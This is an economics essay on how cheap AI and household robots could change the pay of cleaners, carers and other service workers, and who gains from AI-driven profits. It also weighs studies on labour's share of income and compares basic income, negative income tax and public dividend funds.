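A robot that took almost five times as long as a cleaner would still break even, as long as nobody had to help it. Price is already less of an obstacle than ability, at least for households that use a lot of paid help. A couple who pay for eight hours of cleaning a month spend $160, so renting a robot for $499 would be more expensive. A family with a full-time housekeeper has far more to save, so robots that work without help would probably threaten the jobs of regular staff in wealthy homes before those of cleaners who come every two weeks. Like the employers in *El Norte*, those families could also afford to keep both a machine and a housekeeper if they like having a person around.

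Cheaper machines that do a single job may matter sooner. DroneXL notes that in the same week 1X opened orders for NEO, the drone maker DJI launched a robot vacuum in Europe that cleans floors without help for a fraction of NEO's price. Home care will probably take longest, since a robot that can lift 68 kg may still be unable to lift a frightened person out of a bath. 1X hopes that NEO will eventually help elderly and disabled people, but Abdullahi reports that the company is still refining these uses.

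### Cheap AI and cheap robots pull in opposite directions

Cheap robots reduce servant work because families can use them instead of paying a servant's wage. But if cheap AI replaces office workers who then have to look for work in private homes, servants' wages fall relative to those of people who still have good jobs, and more families hire servants.

That result depends on whose pay AI cuts. In Krenz and Strulik's account, automation in firms widened the pay gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers. But AI does thinking tasks, so it could cut the pay of the lawyers and analysts who hire nannies. The table starts from a professional earning $40 an hour and a cleaner earning $20, and keeps the servant's productivity at 0.92.

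| What AI does to pay | Professional | Cleaner | Wage ratio | Gain per dollar of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $40 | $20 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Pushes clerks into cleaning | $40 | $16 | 2.5 | 1.30 |
| Cuts professional pay | $30 | $20 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Cuts both by a quarter | $30 | $15 | 2 | 0.84 |

In the third case, the professionals do more of their own housework, and servant work shrinks unless owners hire the staff. In the last case, the professionals have as much reason to hire servants as before, though everyone in the table is poorer. The history since 1960 is therefore an uncertain guide to AI, because the gap between the better-paid and everyone else widened in that period, and automation that hits the better-paid first might not have the same effect.

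Robots would also limit cleaners' pay. If a machine can do an hour's cleaning for $8, a cleaner can charge more than that only to customers who prefer a person or to homes with too little work for a robot. Cleaners who lost their jobs would compete for other low-paid work, which could push down wages there too. In Krenz and Strulik's model, low-skilled wages fall more than twice as far when there are no servant jobs.

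For now, cheap AI is affecting work sooner than household robots are, because AI can already draft a contract for pennies while NEO still needs a person's help with chores. A displaced clerk who turns to cleaning or childcare in 2026 will mostly compete with other people. How long this lasts depends partly on how fast AI improves, since better AI would let the robots work alone.

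## What decides the pay of personal-service workers

The pay of a clerk who moves into cleaning or care work depends on how much buyers spend on such services, how many other people want the jobs, what other work she could do, and the cost of a machine that could do the job. Spending and the number of workers are enough to estimate her pay roughly.

Suppose owners receive half of national income and spend a fifth of their share, or 10% of national income, on personal services. If those services employ 40% of people, each worker gets a quarter of average income (10% ÷ 40%). If owners spend three-fifths of their share instead, each worker gets three-quarters of average income.

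This leaves out what workers buy from one another. A nanny gets her hair cut, for example, and the hairdresser pays a tutor for her son. The last column of the table assumes that workers of all kinds, who receive the other half of national income, also spend a fifth of their income on personal services.

| Part of owners' income spent on services | Service worker's pay, if only owners buy | Service worker's pay, if workers also spend a fifth |
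|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 25% of average income | 50% |
| Two-fifths | 50% | 75% |
| Three-fifths | 75% | 100% |

The calculation also assumes that workers receive every dollar customers pay. If agencies, rent and equipment take a third of the price, all these figures fall by a third. The figures also measure pay relative to other people's income, not what it buys. If AI made the country four times as rich, a quarter of the average income would buy about as much as the average income does today. Service workers could then live comfortably by today's standards and still be far poorer than the people they served.

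Household budgets suggest that three-fifths is a long way off. Mazzolari and Ragusa (2013), in *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets*, added up what American families spent on services they could have provided for themselves, such as restaurant meals, cleaning, repairs and babysitting. In 2004 these services made up 4.5% of spending in households headed by someone who had not finished high school, and 11% in those headed by someone with a postgraduate degree. If owners spent 11% of their income this way and nobody else bought anything, 40% of the population would each live on about 14% of average income. That forecast is too gloomy, because the 11% leaves out schools and health care, and owners may spend differently from professionals.

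### More buyers against more workers

Suppose 100 carers earn $20 an hour and 25 displaced office workers want to join them. The table shows the wage at which all 125 would find work, if the wage is the whole price of care.

| Price elasticity of demand for care | 25% more carers | 25% more carers, and buyers want 50% more care at any given price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $12.80 | $28.80 |
| 1 | $16.00 | $24.00 |
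| 2 | $17.89 | $21.91 |

Carers' pay falls if their number grows faster than demand for care, and rises if demand grows faster. These changes are largest when the amount people buy depends little on price. This is probably true of care for a frail parent, since few families would buy twice as much at half the price. Carers' pay could therefore fall sharply if many displaced clerks took up the work, but an ageing population or a generous public programme could raise it just as sharply.

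The Baumol effect raises carers' pay because employers have to match what carers could earn in other jobs. Imas welcomes the effect, writing that the high cost of human services goes from being a budget problem to being a solution for the labour market, a point he credits to the writer Saffron Huang. But a country can spend more on care without raising carers' wages, by hiring more of them. And if AI replaced office workers, more people would compete for care jobs and carers would have fewer other employers to turn to.

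Autor thinks the clerks and machine operators whom computers pushed into service jobs had already pressed down wages that were low to begin with.

### What happened to service pay after 1980

Real hourly pay in those jobs still rose by roughly a tenth between 1980 and 2005 among Americans who had not been to college, according to *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013), Autor and David Dorn's study of cleaners, carers, waiters, guards and similar workers. The share of these Americans' working hours spent in such jobs rose from about 13% to 20% over the same period. In areas that began with a lot of routine work, employers adopted more computers, more low-skilled people moved into services, and earnings grew at both the top and the bottom of the pay scale.

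Autor and Dorn argue that computers made goods cheaper, but people didn't see cheap goods as a replacement for a haircut or a meal out. They bought more goods and more services, so demand for service workers grew along with the rest of the economy. Competition from more workers entering these jobs may have held pay back without outweighing that demand.

Service workers' pay rose by only a tenth in 25 years, however, while American output per person grew by well over half. They could buy slightly more than before, but they fell far behind average living standards. By the strict definition of mass employment, those years were a failure for them, even though jobs were plentiful.

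Some of the extra demand came from high earners. Mazzolari and Ragusa compared 242 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2005 to see whether home services grew faster where the gap between high earners and everyone else widened more. Falling pay for cleaners also makes a city more unequal, and it could create jobs by making cleaning cheaper. To separate this from the effect of high earners' spending, they predicted each city's inequality from the occupations of its top earners in 1980 and the growth of pay in those occupations in other cities.

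In cities where the top tenth's share of wages grew by four percentage points more than elsewhere, hours worked in home services grew about 8% more. Applied to the whole country, these estimates imply that the top tenth's growing share of wages caused about a tenth of the growth in home services' share of less educated workers' jobs during the 1980s, and about a third during the 1990s. This contribution was larger in the 1990s because the highest salaries rose much faster then.

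The effect on pay was small. The same four-point rise went with a 1.6% increase in the average hourly pay of less educated workers in home services, compared with 1.1% in other jobs. Near the bottom of the pay scale, home-service workers gained 0.4% while others lost 1.2%. Having rich neighbours seems to have helped the worst-paid a little. But the estimates imply that in 2000 a home-service worker earned about 22% less than a similar worker in another job. Mazzolari and Ragusa call their city-level wage results "suggestive at best", partly because rich residents push up rents, so employers may have to pay more for their staff to afford to live nearby.

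### Low-paid jobs around high-paid ones

The economist Enrico Moretti made the best-known estimate of how many local jobs well-paid workers create. In a passage quoted in Brookings' *Multiplier effects connecting the innovation and opportunity agendas*, he reports that each new high-tech job in an American metropolitan area leads in the long run to five more outside high tech. Two are professional jobs, such as doctors and lawyers, and three are jobs such as waiters and shop assistants. By this estimate, Apple's 12,000 employees in Cupertino supported 60,000 other jobs, 36,000 of them unskilled. Moretti and Thulin (2012), in *Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden*, also found a particularly large effect for high-tech and highly educated workers.

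Other estimates are much lower. Van Dijk (2015) reworked an earlier Moretti study and found 84 extra local jobs for every 100 new jobs in businesses that sell outside their own city, where Moretti had found 159. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, used newer methods and found even fewer extra jobs, though high-tech jobs added more than others did.

| Estimate | Type of new job | Extra local jobs per 100 new ones |
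|---|---|---|
| Moretti | High-tech, United States | 500 |
| van Dijk | Businesses selling outside the city, United States | 84 |
| Bartik and Sotherland | Jobs of all kinds, United States | About 50 |
| Lee and Clarke | High-tech, Britain | About 70 |

The British figure comes from *Do low-skilled workers gain from high-tech employment growth?*, in which Lee and Clarke followed local labour markets from 2009 to 2015. They found that ten new high-tech jobs created about seven local service jobs, around six of which went to low-skilled workers. Yet the average wage of low-skilled workers fell. Nextgov's *The Benefits of High-Tech Job Growth Don't Trickle Down* (2019) attributes the fall to the poor pay of the new service jobs, and reports that high housing costs took a further part of what people earned.

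An average can fall without anyone taking a pay cut. If 100 low-skilled workers earn £10 an hour and ten unemployed people find jobs at £8, the average drops to £9.82, even though the ten are better off and the other 100 earn the same as before. Lee and Clarke's result is therefore bad news about the quality of the new jobs, but it doesn't show that high-tech growth lowered the pay of people already in work. Rent is a more serious problem, because those people pay it too.

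All these studies measure what happens when a city gains well-paid employees, who buy lunch, hire cleaners and pay for childcare. An AI company that doubles its revenue without hiring brings its city fewer such customers than one that grows by hiring. The extra profit goes to shareholders, who may live elsewhere and, on Imas's assumptions about owners, spend a smaller share of it than employees would.

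### The cost of a replacement

Even rich buyers and a shortage of workers can't push pay above the cost of a machine that does the job equally well. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what follows in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). He imagines an economy that has artificial general intelligence, which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers, and whose supply of computing power keeps growing. Physical work counts as well, so "computing" here includes the energy that runs the machines. (Restrepo has sat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.)

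His limit on pay is

highest hourly pay = computing needed for an hour of the work × what a unit of computing could earn elsewhere

Suppose a unit of computing could earn $10 elsewhere. If AI needs three units to do an hour of bookkeeping and eight to do an hour of care, nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than $30 an hour or a carer more than $80. The price of an AI appointment set the same kind of limit on what Noah Smith's human doctor could earn.

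A carer may earn far less than the limit. Restrepo separates *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality and the arts. An economy can't keep growing without more and more bottleneck work, so AI eventually does all of it, sometimes alongside people. Growth doesn't require more supplementary work, and some of that may remain entirely human because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using computing instead. If care belongs in this group and carers earn $18 an hour, nobody will spend $80 on computing to replace an hour of their work. Dean similarly argued that low pay protects care jobs from machines.

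Computing power grows over time, but the number of people doesn't. The table treats all human work as equal to 100 units of computing and assumes everyone earns the highest pay Restrepo's limit allows.

| Computing in use | Total output, in units of computing | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

A worker earns the same amount in every row. If everyone works, that amount is half of average income in the top row and a hundredth in the bottom row. Owners who tried to spend three-fifths of such an income on human service would bid wages up to the limit, beyond which machines would be better value.

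Restrepo assumes that the amount of computing each task needs eventually stops falling. Until then, every improvement in AI lowers the limit on pay, unless computing becomes more valuable in other uses. So pay could fall in a job that AI can do but hasn't yet taken over.

The argument also assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a person. Restrepo asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He suggests that most people wouldn't keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked a human touch. This is persuasive for medicine. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, give sport as a counterexample, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. If no amount of computing can replace a runner, nothing in Restrepo's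 formula limits what the runner earns. Imas's proposed experiments would have to measure how many carers and teachers are like runners in this respect.

Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo's model assumes people spend their money in the same proportions however rich they become. Lashkari's own research with Comin and Mestieri contradicts that assumption. This objection supports Imas's argument, since demand for human work could keep growing, but only where buyers won't accept a machine.

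Restrepo thinks workers as a group will be better off. He argues that total wages can't end up below their old level in a competitive economy, because some workers could then set up a zone without AI and produce and earn what they did before. Wages in some occupations could still fall, so carers could lose while electricians gain. The argument also fails if the zone has to compete with data centres for scarce land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to help increase the supply of both. Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured", because Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation by computers. Today's economy already has some, and going from partial to full automation could still make workers poorer. They also fear that owners with enough political power might not pay workers what their work is worth.

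How quickly automation changes wages depends on whether computing power or technical know-how is in short supply. If computing power is scarce, firms automate one task at a time as computing becomes affordable, and wages move gradually. If know-how is scarce, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly, and once the last task in a job is automated, pay drops immediately to the cost of the machine. Workers whose skills remain scarce can meanwhile do very well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports that construction workers on American data centres earn an average of about $81,800, roughly 32% more than those on other sites, according to the hiring platform Skillit.

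The transition could take a long time in some jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of work that computer vision could already do, such as visual inspection. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automating it halved every year. Epoch's estimates for language models show a much faster fall in cost, but a company automating inspection also has to pay for cameras and for fitting the system to its premises.

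### Why a nurse earns more than a care aide

The value of human contact does not set wages. Care aides wash, dress and feed people in their own homes, yet they were among the worst-paid workers in America in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupation | Median annual pay | Compared with the median for all jobs ($49,500) | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | $34,900 | 71% | Short training |
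| Elementary school teachers | $62,300 | 126% | Degree and, in state schools, a licence |
| Registered nurses | $93,600 | 189% | Nursing qualification and a licence |

These are full-time rates, and many aides work part-time, so their actual earnings are often lower.

Training and licences explain much of the difference. A laid-off office worker can start as an aide within weeks but needs years to qualify as a nurse, so displaced workers would crowd into aide jobs first. A licence can also remove Restrepo's limit for as long as the law stands. California, for example, requires hospitals to maintain a minimum ratio of nurses to patients, and they can't meet that requirement with software, however cheap it is. These rules raise costs for patients and taxpayers and exclude people who could do the job well but can't get the licence.

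AI may change how much training a job takes. Imas summarises a paper in which Autor and Neil Thompson found that automation can raise or lower pay. Accounting software did the simpler part of bookkeeping clerks' work, so the jobs that remained were more specialised, fewer people qualified for them and pay rose. Stock-control systems did the harder part of warehouse workers' jobs, so more people could do the work and pay fell. AI that writes up a nurse's notes would do a simpler part of the job, as the accounting software did. AI that decides when a patient needs a doctor would do a harder part, and if the licensing rules were then relaxed, nurses' pay would probably fall towards that of aides.

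Teachers, like nursery workers, serve many families at once. In a class of 20, a teacher earning $62,300 a year costs about $3,100 per child, while a full-time aide serves one or two people at a time. Taxes also pay for most schooling.

Public money doesn't guarantee good pay, because the government may be the only large buyer and can set a low price. Suppose Medicaid pays a home-care agency $25 an hour, and the agency needs $7 of that for travel, training and administration. It can't pay its aides more than $18 for long. If it has been paying $15 and keeping $3 as profit, a union or an $18 minimum wage could raise pay by a fifth without reducing the amount of care. But a $20 minimum would leave the agency $2 short on every hour, and it would have to cut visits or close unless the state raised its rate to $27. (The federal minimum wage in 2024 was $7.25, less than half of what a typical aide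 earned, so only higher state or city minimums made much difference.)

Australia raised the wage and the public rate for aged care together. Its Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal, sets minimum pay for whole industries. After trade unions brought a case, the commission decided that existing rates undervalued aged-care work, which is done mostly by women, and raised the minimum for direct-care workers by 15% from the middle of 2023. The federal government agreed to fund the increase, so care homes didn't have to cut staff to pay for it. The United States has no equivalent tribunal. Each state sets its own Medicaid rates, and unions usually have to bargain with one employer at a time. An American aide on $34,900 would gain about $5,200 a year from a rise like Australia's, and would still earn nearly a fifth less than the median worker.

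## Where the income from AI is going and what could spread it

When AI cuts a company's costs, it can raise its staff's pay, keep the saving as profit or lower its prices. In the United States in 2026, profits are growing fast, workers' share of income has hit record lows on the usual measures, and overall prices are still rising. These figures cover the entire economy, so they can't isolate the effect of AI, but they show who is getting the new income as AI spreads.

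### Pay, profits and prices

US workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The share was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures from the Wall Street Journal's Greg Ip cited by Post Labor Investing (2026). It therefore fell by about 1.8 points over the latest year, or nearly $600 billion a year. A five-point fall costs the average worker about $10,000 a year, according to the economist Justin Wolfers's podcast Platypus Economics, so a 1.8-point fall would cost about $3,600.

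Pay can rise while labor's share of income falls, as Autor and Kausik showed, but recently pay has hardly risen. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein quotes Ip's finding that real hourly wages have risen 3% since the end of 2019, while profits have risen 50%.

Profits reached 13.37% of GDP in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). They grew 23% over the year while GDP grew 6% in current dollars, so they were about 11.5% of GDP a year earlier. Profits' share therefore rose by roughly as many points as workers' share fell. The match is partly luck, because the two shares are measured against slightly different totals and statisticians revise both, but it suggests that most of the share workers lost that year went to companies.

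Gains from lower prices are harder to find. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), though they might have risen faster without AI. The official price index probably also misses some savings, because a tenant who gets free advice from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200 saves money without any business cutting its prices.

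### What counts as workers' income

*Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York, divides up each dollar of gross income for the second quarter of 2026. Workers' share was 50.4%, but owners did not receive all of the rest. DiSalvo and York wrote the paper for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment.

| Where a dollar of gross income went | Cents |
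|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| Company profits after tax, interest and rent | Almost 17 |
| Income of the self-employed and partnerships | 6.7 |
| Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software | Almost 17 |
| Taxes on production and company profits | 9.8 |

DiSalvo and York leave out depreciation and taxes, because money that replaces a worn-out computer, for example, isn't available for anyone to spend. Workers receive 68.3% of what remains. That share was about 69% in the late 1940s and 75% in the 1970s, so they conclude that it has returned to about its late-1940s level rather than fallen to a record low.

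Their correction matters particularly for AI because AI chips lose value quickly, so a boom in data centres raises depreciation and lowers workers' share of gross income even if owners gain nothing. But their figures also show that owners' share of net income rose from about 13% in the late 1940s to 17% in 2000 and 22.6% now. The comparison with the 1940s makes the present look better for workers than it is, because farmers and other self-employed people received 18% of net income then and only 9.1% now, and much of that income was payment for their own work. The increase since 2000 alone is worth about $1.3 trillion a year to owners.

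The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different series, which leaves out government and farms and adds an estimated wage for the self-employed. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports that workers' share in this series was 52.8% in the second quarter, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. DiSalvo and York object to the estimated wage. The bureau assumes that business owners pay themselves what an average employee earns per hour and treats the rest of their income as a return on capital. DiSalvo and York calculate that the part assigned to capital has grown from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half. But the series fell by 1.6% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), and such a gradual shift can't account for much of a one-year drop.

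Part of the long decline in workers' share of income comes from pay being relabelled as profit. After a tax reform in 1986, many doctors, lawyers and consultants reorganised their firms so that they could take income as business profit instead of salary. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) estimate in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* that this explains a third of the fall in workers' share of corporate income between 1978 and 2017. The Becker Friedman Institute gives the unadjusted fall as five points, from 62.9% to 57.9%, so about 3.4 points were real. Pay in company shares causes a similar problem because tax rules count part of the gain as capital income, as Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) explains. Both corrections mostly raise the measured earnings of well-paid people, such as AI engineers with stock options, rather than those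 of low-paid workers such as cleaners.

ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* argues that a smaller share for wages doesn't necessarily mean a larger share for profits. That is correct as accounting, but profits grew in the latest year.

It is unclear whether AI caused any of this. Haver Analytics found that most of the decline happened between 2000 and 2022, when its measure of workers' share fell from 69% to 61%, and found no additional effect from AI up to early 2026. Workers have fared worse in the two quarters since then. Before 2000, workers' share usually rose again late in an economic expansion, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog. Bernstein finds it unusual that the share is now falling while unemployment is low, since employers competing for staff normally have to pay more. He also mentions inflation caused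 by war, which cuts real pay regardless of AI.

### What data centres take from other employers

The Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman thinks AI is already holding wages down by drawing investment away from other uses, whether or not it replaces any workers. His example in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026) is a typical AI training campus, which costs $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, so the same $8.2 billion spent elsewhere would equip more than 10,000 workers.

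Krugman, citing a forecast by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, expects the big technology companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centres by 2032. At $700,000 a worker, that would equip about 14 million people. Krugman roughly estimates that the money will employ ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026), he predicts that workers will compete for fewer openings, so wages will grow more slowly and might fall in real terms. He doesn't expect unemployment to rise by ten million.

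This works only if data centres displace other investment rather than add to it. *AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) describes how that happens. When unemployment is low and savings are limited, heavy borrowing by technology companies pushes up interest rates. The extra interest leads a housebuilder with a 30-year loan to drop a project, but matters little to a firm buying chips that will be obsolete in a few years. Data centres also raise the prices of electricity and memory chips. Since the start of 2023, investment in technology has risen as a share of GDP and all other investment has fallen. Both rose during the internet boom of the 1990s, mainly because foreigners lent America the money, and Krugman sees no sign of such an inflow now.

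His story is close to Ricardo's machine example, and it puts numbers on the worry that owners may invest without paying many wages. The ten million is probably too high. National totals of fixed assets normally include houses and roads, which employ few people once built, and Krugman thinks housing is one of the main things data centres displace. The staff of a data centre are also a poor measure of its effect on jobs, because most of that effect is in the firms that use the AI, where it could be better or worse. And central banks raised interest rates after 2021 to fight inflation, which would have cut housebuilding anyway.

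### The missing office jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. That is 1.5 million fewer than it would have if they had kept growing as they did between 2005 and 2019, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, an organisation that helps workers adapt to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The institute found few signs of mass layoffs. Employers have mostly stopped hiring instead, and in industries that use a lot of AI, the share of vacancies open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average.

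The size of the gap depends on which past years set the trend. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated it at 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs* (Levanon), largely because he extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019. Neither trend is obviously right, since white-collar work could not outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

The timing also makes it doubtful that AI started the decline in employment. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts the peak of employment in these industries in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when no firm could yet have reorganised its work around it. The Burning Glass researchers accept that fast-rising interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic partly explain the decline. But output in these industries has kept growing with fewer staff, as it would if AI were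 now doing part of the work.

Studies that follow individual workers have found small effects or none. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with their official pay records. Chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours by 2024, and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. By contrast, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell 13% relative to other jobs, even after allowing for troubles that affected a whole firm. Both findings could be right if firms keep their existing staff and hire fewer beginners. Both studies cover AI much weaker than the models of late 2026.

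Better data would help only to a limited extent, because a firm that leaves a vacancy unfilled doesn't record why, and the person it would have hired never appears in the figures as someone AI displaced. Researchers who compare exposed occupations with others can miss effects on both, for example when a would-be analyst takes a café job that somebody else would have got. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* notes that new kinds of work are also hard to see because official categories are slow to include them. The most worrying number for the pessimistic case may be the 4.4 million jobs outside white-collar work. It shows that Americans are still finding jobs, but not whether those jobs pay as well as the missing ones.

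### Who owns the shares and who does the shopping

Higher profits would do little harm if most people owned a good part of the companies. Roughly six in ten American families own shares, including in pension accounts, but most own very little. The Federal Reserve estimates that in 2025 the richest 1% of households owned about half of all the shares that households own, and the poorer half owned about 1%. The table divides the $600 billion that workers lost over the latest year in proportion to those holdings, as if all of it went to American shareholders before tax.

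| Households, by wealth | Part of household-owned shares | Gain per household |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | $231,000 |
| Next 9% | 37% | $19,000 |
| Next 40% | 12% | $1,400 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $92 |

A household in the poorer half with one average earner would gain $92 as an owner and lose about $3,600 as a worker. At the very top, 19 households added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years, the economist Gabriel Zucman told the New York Times in April 2026. *AI spending makes sense if most of the labor cost disappears*, a post by intercst on an investors' forum, quotes the passage. Most of the $1.8 trillion came from the rising price of shares those households already held, and the gain would shrink if investors lost faith in AI.

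Consumer spending is less concentrated than wealth, though economists disagree about how much less. Moody's Analytics used data on household earnings and saving to estimate that the top tenth of earners accounted for about 49% of spending in mid-2025. In the government's survey of purchases, the richest *fifth* accounted for a little under 40%, although rich households are less likely to answer such surveys and tend to forget some of what they spent. If Moody's is right, businesses can already do well by selling mainly to a rich minority. That minority is still far larger than the 19 households, and many of its members live on salaries that AI could cut.

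### When AI sellers can name their price

The split between profits and prices depends partly on how much competition AI companies face. In the accounting firm example, AI replaced $200 of staff time for a $20 fee. An AI company with no rivals could charge nearly $200, and the firm would still buy. The table assumes that accounting firms compete with one another, so they pass any saving on to the shopkeeper.

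| AI seller's charge per set of accounts | Price of the accounts | Shopkeeper saves | Staff pay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $220 | $180 | $200 |
| $100 | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| $190 | $390 | $10 | $200 |

In the last row, the clerks lose their work and hardly anyone gets cheaper accounts. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model this problem for a whole country. A foreign company sells AI to local firms, so its profits leave the country. It charges about the most that firms will pay to replace workers. That price depends on what the displaced workers could earn elsewhere, because a firm that can hire people cheaply won't pay much for AI.

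The seller can charge for each use or for access. A charge per use raises the cost of preparing each set of accounts, and therefore its price. An access fee costs small firms more per client. If a licence costs $50,000 a year, a firm with 1,000 clients pays $50 per client, but a firm with 200 clients pays $250 and can't compete. Fewer firms survive, and customers have less choice. Athey and Scott Morton find that if a government caps one of the two charges, the seller raises the other, so the government would have to regulate both.

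Unskilled workers can also lose twice. Suppose AI first replaces mainly unskilled workers, and their wage falls below what it was before AI. When AI gets cheaper still, it replaces skilled workers too, and most of the industry's remaining workers are unskilled. If the AI seller then raises its price, the industry shrinks and the unskilled wage falls again, even though a more expensive machine normally helps the workers it competes with.

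These results come from a model that makes no estimates for any real country, and Athey and Scott Morton present them as an agenda for research. Prices are somewhat reassuring for now, since the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling and firms can switch between several strong models and free ones such as Qwen3.5. But Athey and Scott Morton point to choke points elsewhere, such as Nvidia's advanced chips, phone operating systems and the office software through which many people reach AI. A seller could keep its price low until its customers had dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work, then raise it.

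Competition among AI sellers moves the gain from the AI company to the shopkeeper, but the clerks still lose $200 of pay in every row. To replace that pay, they need other jobs or a share of the income from somewhere else.

### Three ways to share the income

A *basic income* is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. A *negative income tax*, which Milton Friedman made popular in the 1960s, pays the full amount only to people with no income and withdraws it gradually as they earn. *Shared ownership* gives people a stake in the capital, through a public fund or shares in their own names.

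Any of them can change the lowest wage someone will accept to clean another person's house. Suppose a woman will take a 40-hour job as a housekeeper only if it at least doubles her weekly income. If she has no other income, she has to accept any wage that keeps her fed.

| Her situation | Weekly income without the job | Kept from each dollar earned | Lowest hourly wage she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
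| No support | Nothing | $1 | Whatever she can survive on |
| Basic income, paid for by owners | $400 | $1 | $10 |
| Negative income tax that withdraws 50 cents per dollar | $400 | 50 cents | $20 |
| Dividend from a large public fund | $400 | $1 | $10 |
| Dividend the size of Alaska's | $19 | $1 | Whatever she can survive on |

The negative income tax gives the worker the most bargaining power with an employer because she gains the least by taking the job. A basic income has the same effect if the government pays for it with a 50% tax on all earnings, so how a scheme is funded matters more than what it is called.

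Wage subsidies have the opposite effect. America's Earned Income Tax Credit pays only people who have jobs, so more people look for work and employers can offer lower wages. In *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?*, Jesse Rothstein (2010) simulated the effects of the credit and a negative income tax. A dollar spent on the credit raised workers' incomes by 73 cents, because employers captured the rest through lower wages, while a dollar spent on the negative income tax raised them by $1.39, because employers had to pay more.

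Experiments suggest that a guaranteed income wouldn't make people stop working in large numbers. In an American trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. But a trial that pays only a few people in a city can't show what would happen to wages if everyone there could turn down a bad job, and wages matter most to whether a rich elite ends up served by low-paid workers.

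Servants don't always gain from having a higher minimum wage they will accept. A woman with other income who won't clean for less than $10 an hour would lose most of that work to a home robot that did it for $8. She is better off than a servant with no other income, but her country has moved towards an economy with little paid human work.

The three policies differ more in how quickly they could work. A government that has everyone's bank details can start paying a basic income within weeks, as the United States did with its one-off pandemic payments in April 2020. A negative income tax needs up-to-date information about earnings. A clerk dismissed in March might wait until the following year for a payment if the tax office relies on annual returns, or might have to repay money after finding a job.

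Public funds build up slowly unless the government takes over existing shares. Norway first put money into its oil fund in 1996 and now has around $2 trillion, or roughly $360,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year through its ordinary budget. If it paid that money out instead, each Norwegian would get about $200 a week. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2025 that was $1,000, or $19 a week.

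Cost is the obstacle to moving fast. A basic income of $400 a week for every American adult would cost about $5.5 trillion a year. That is slightly more than the combined total of after-tax company profits, interest and rent in DiSalvo and York's figures, which includes the notional rent that homeowners pay themselves. A negative income tax with the same guarantee would cost much less because people earning $800 a week or more would receive nothing, but everyone earning less than that would lose 50 cents of the payment for each extra dollar they earned. If AI made the country several times richer, it could afford either policy. A country that imports its AI would find either harder to fund because most of the profit it would want to tax is abroad.

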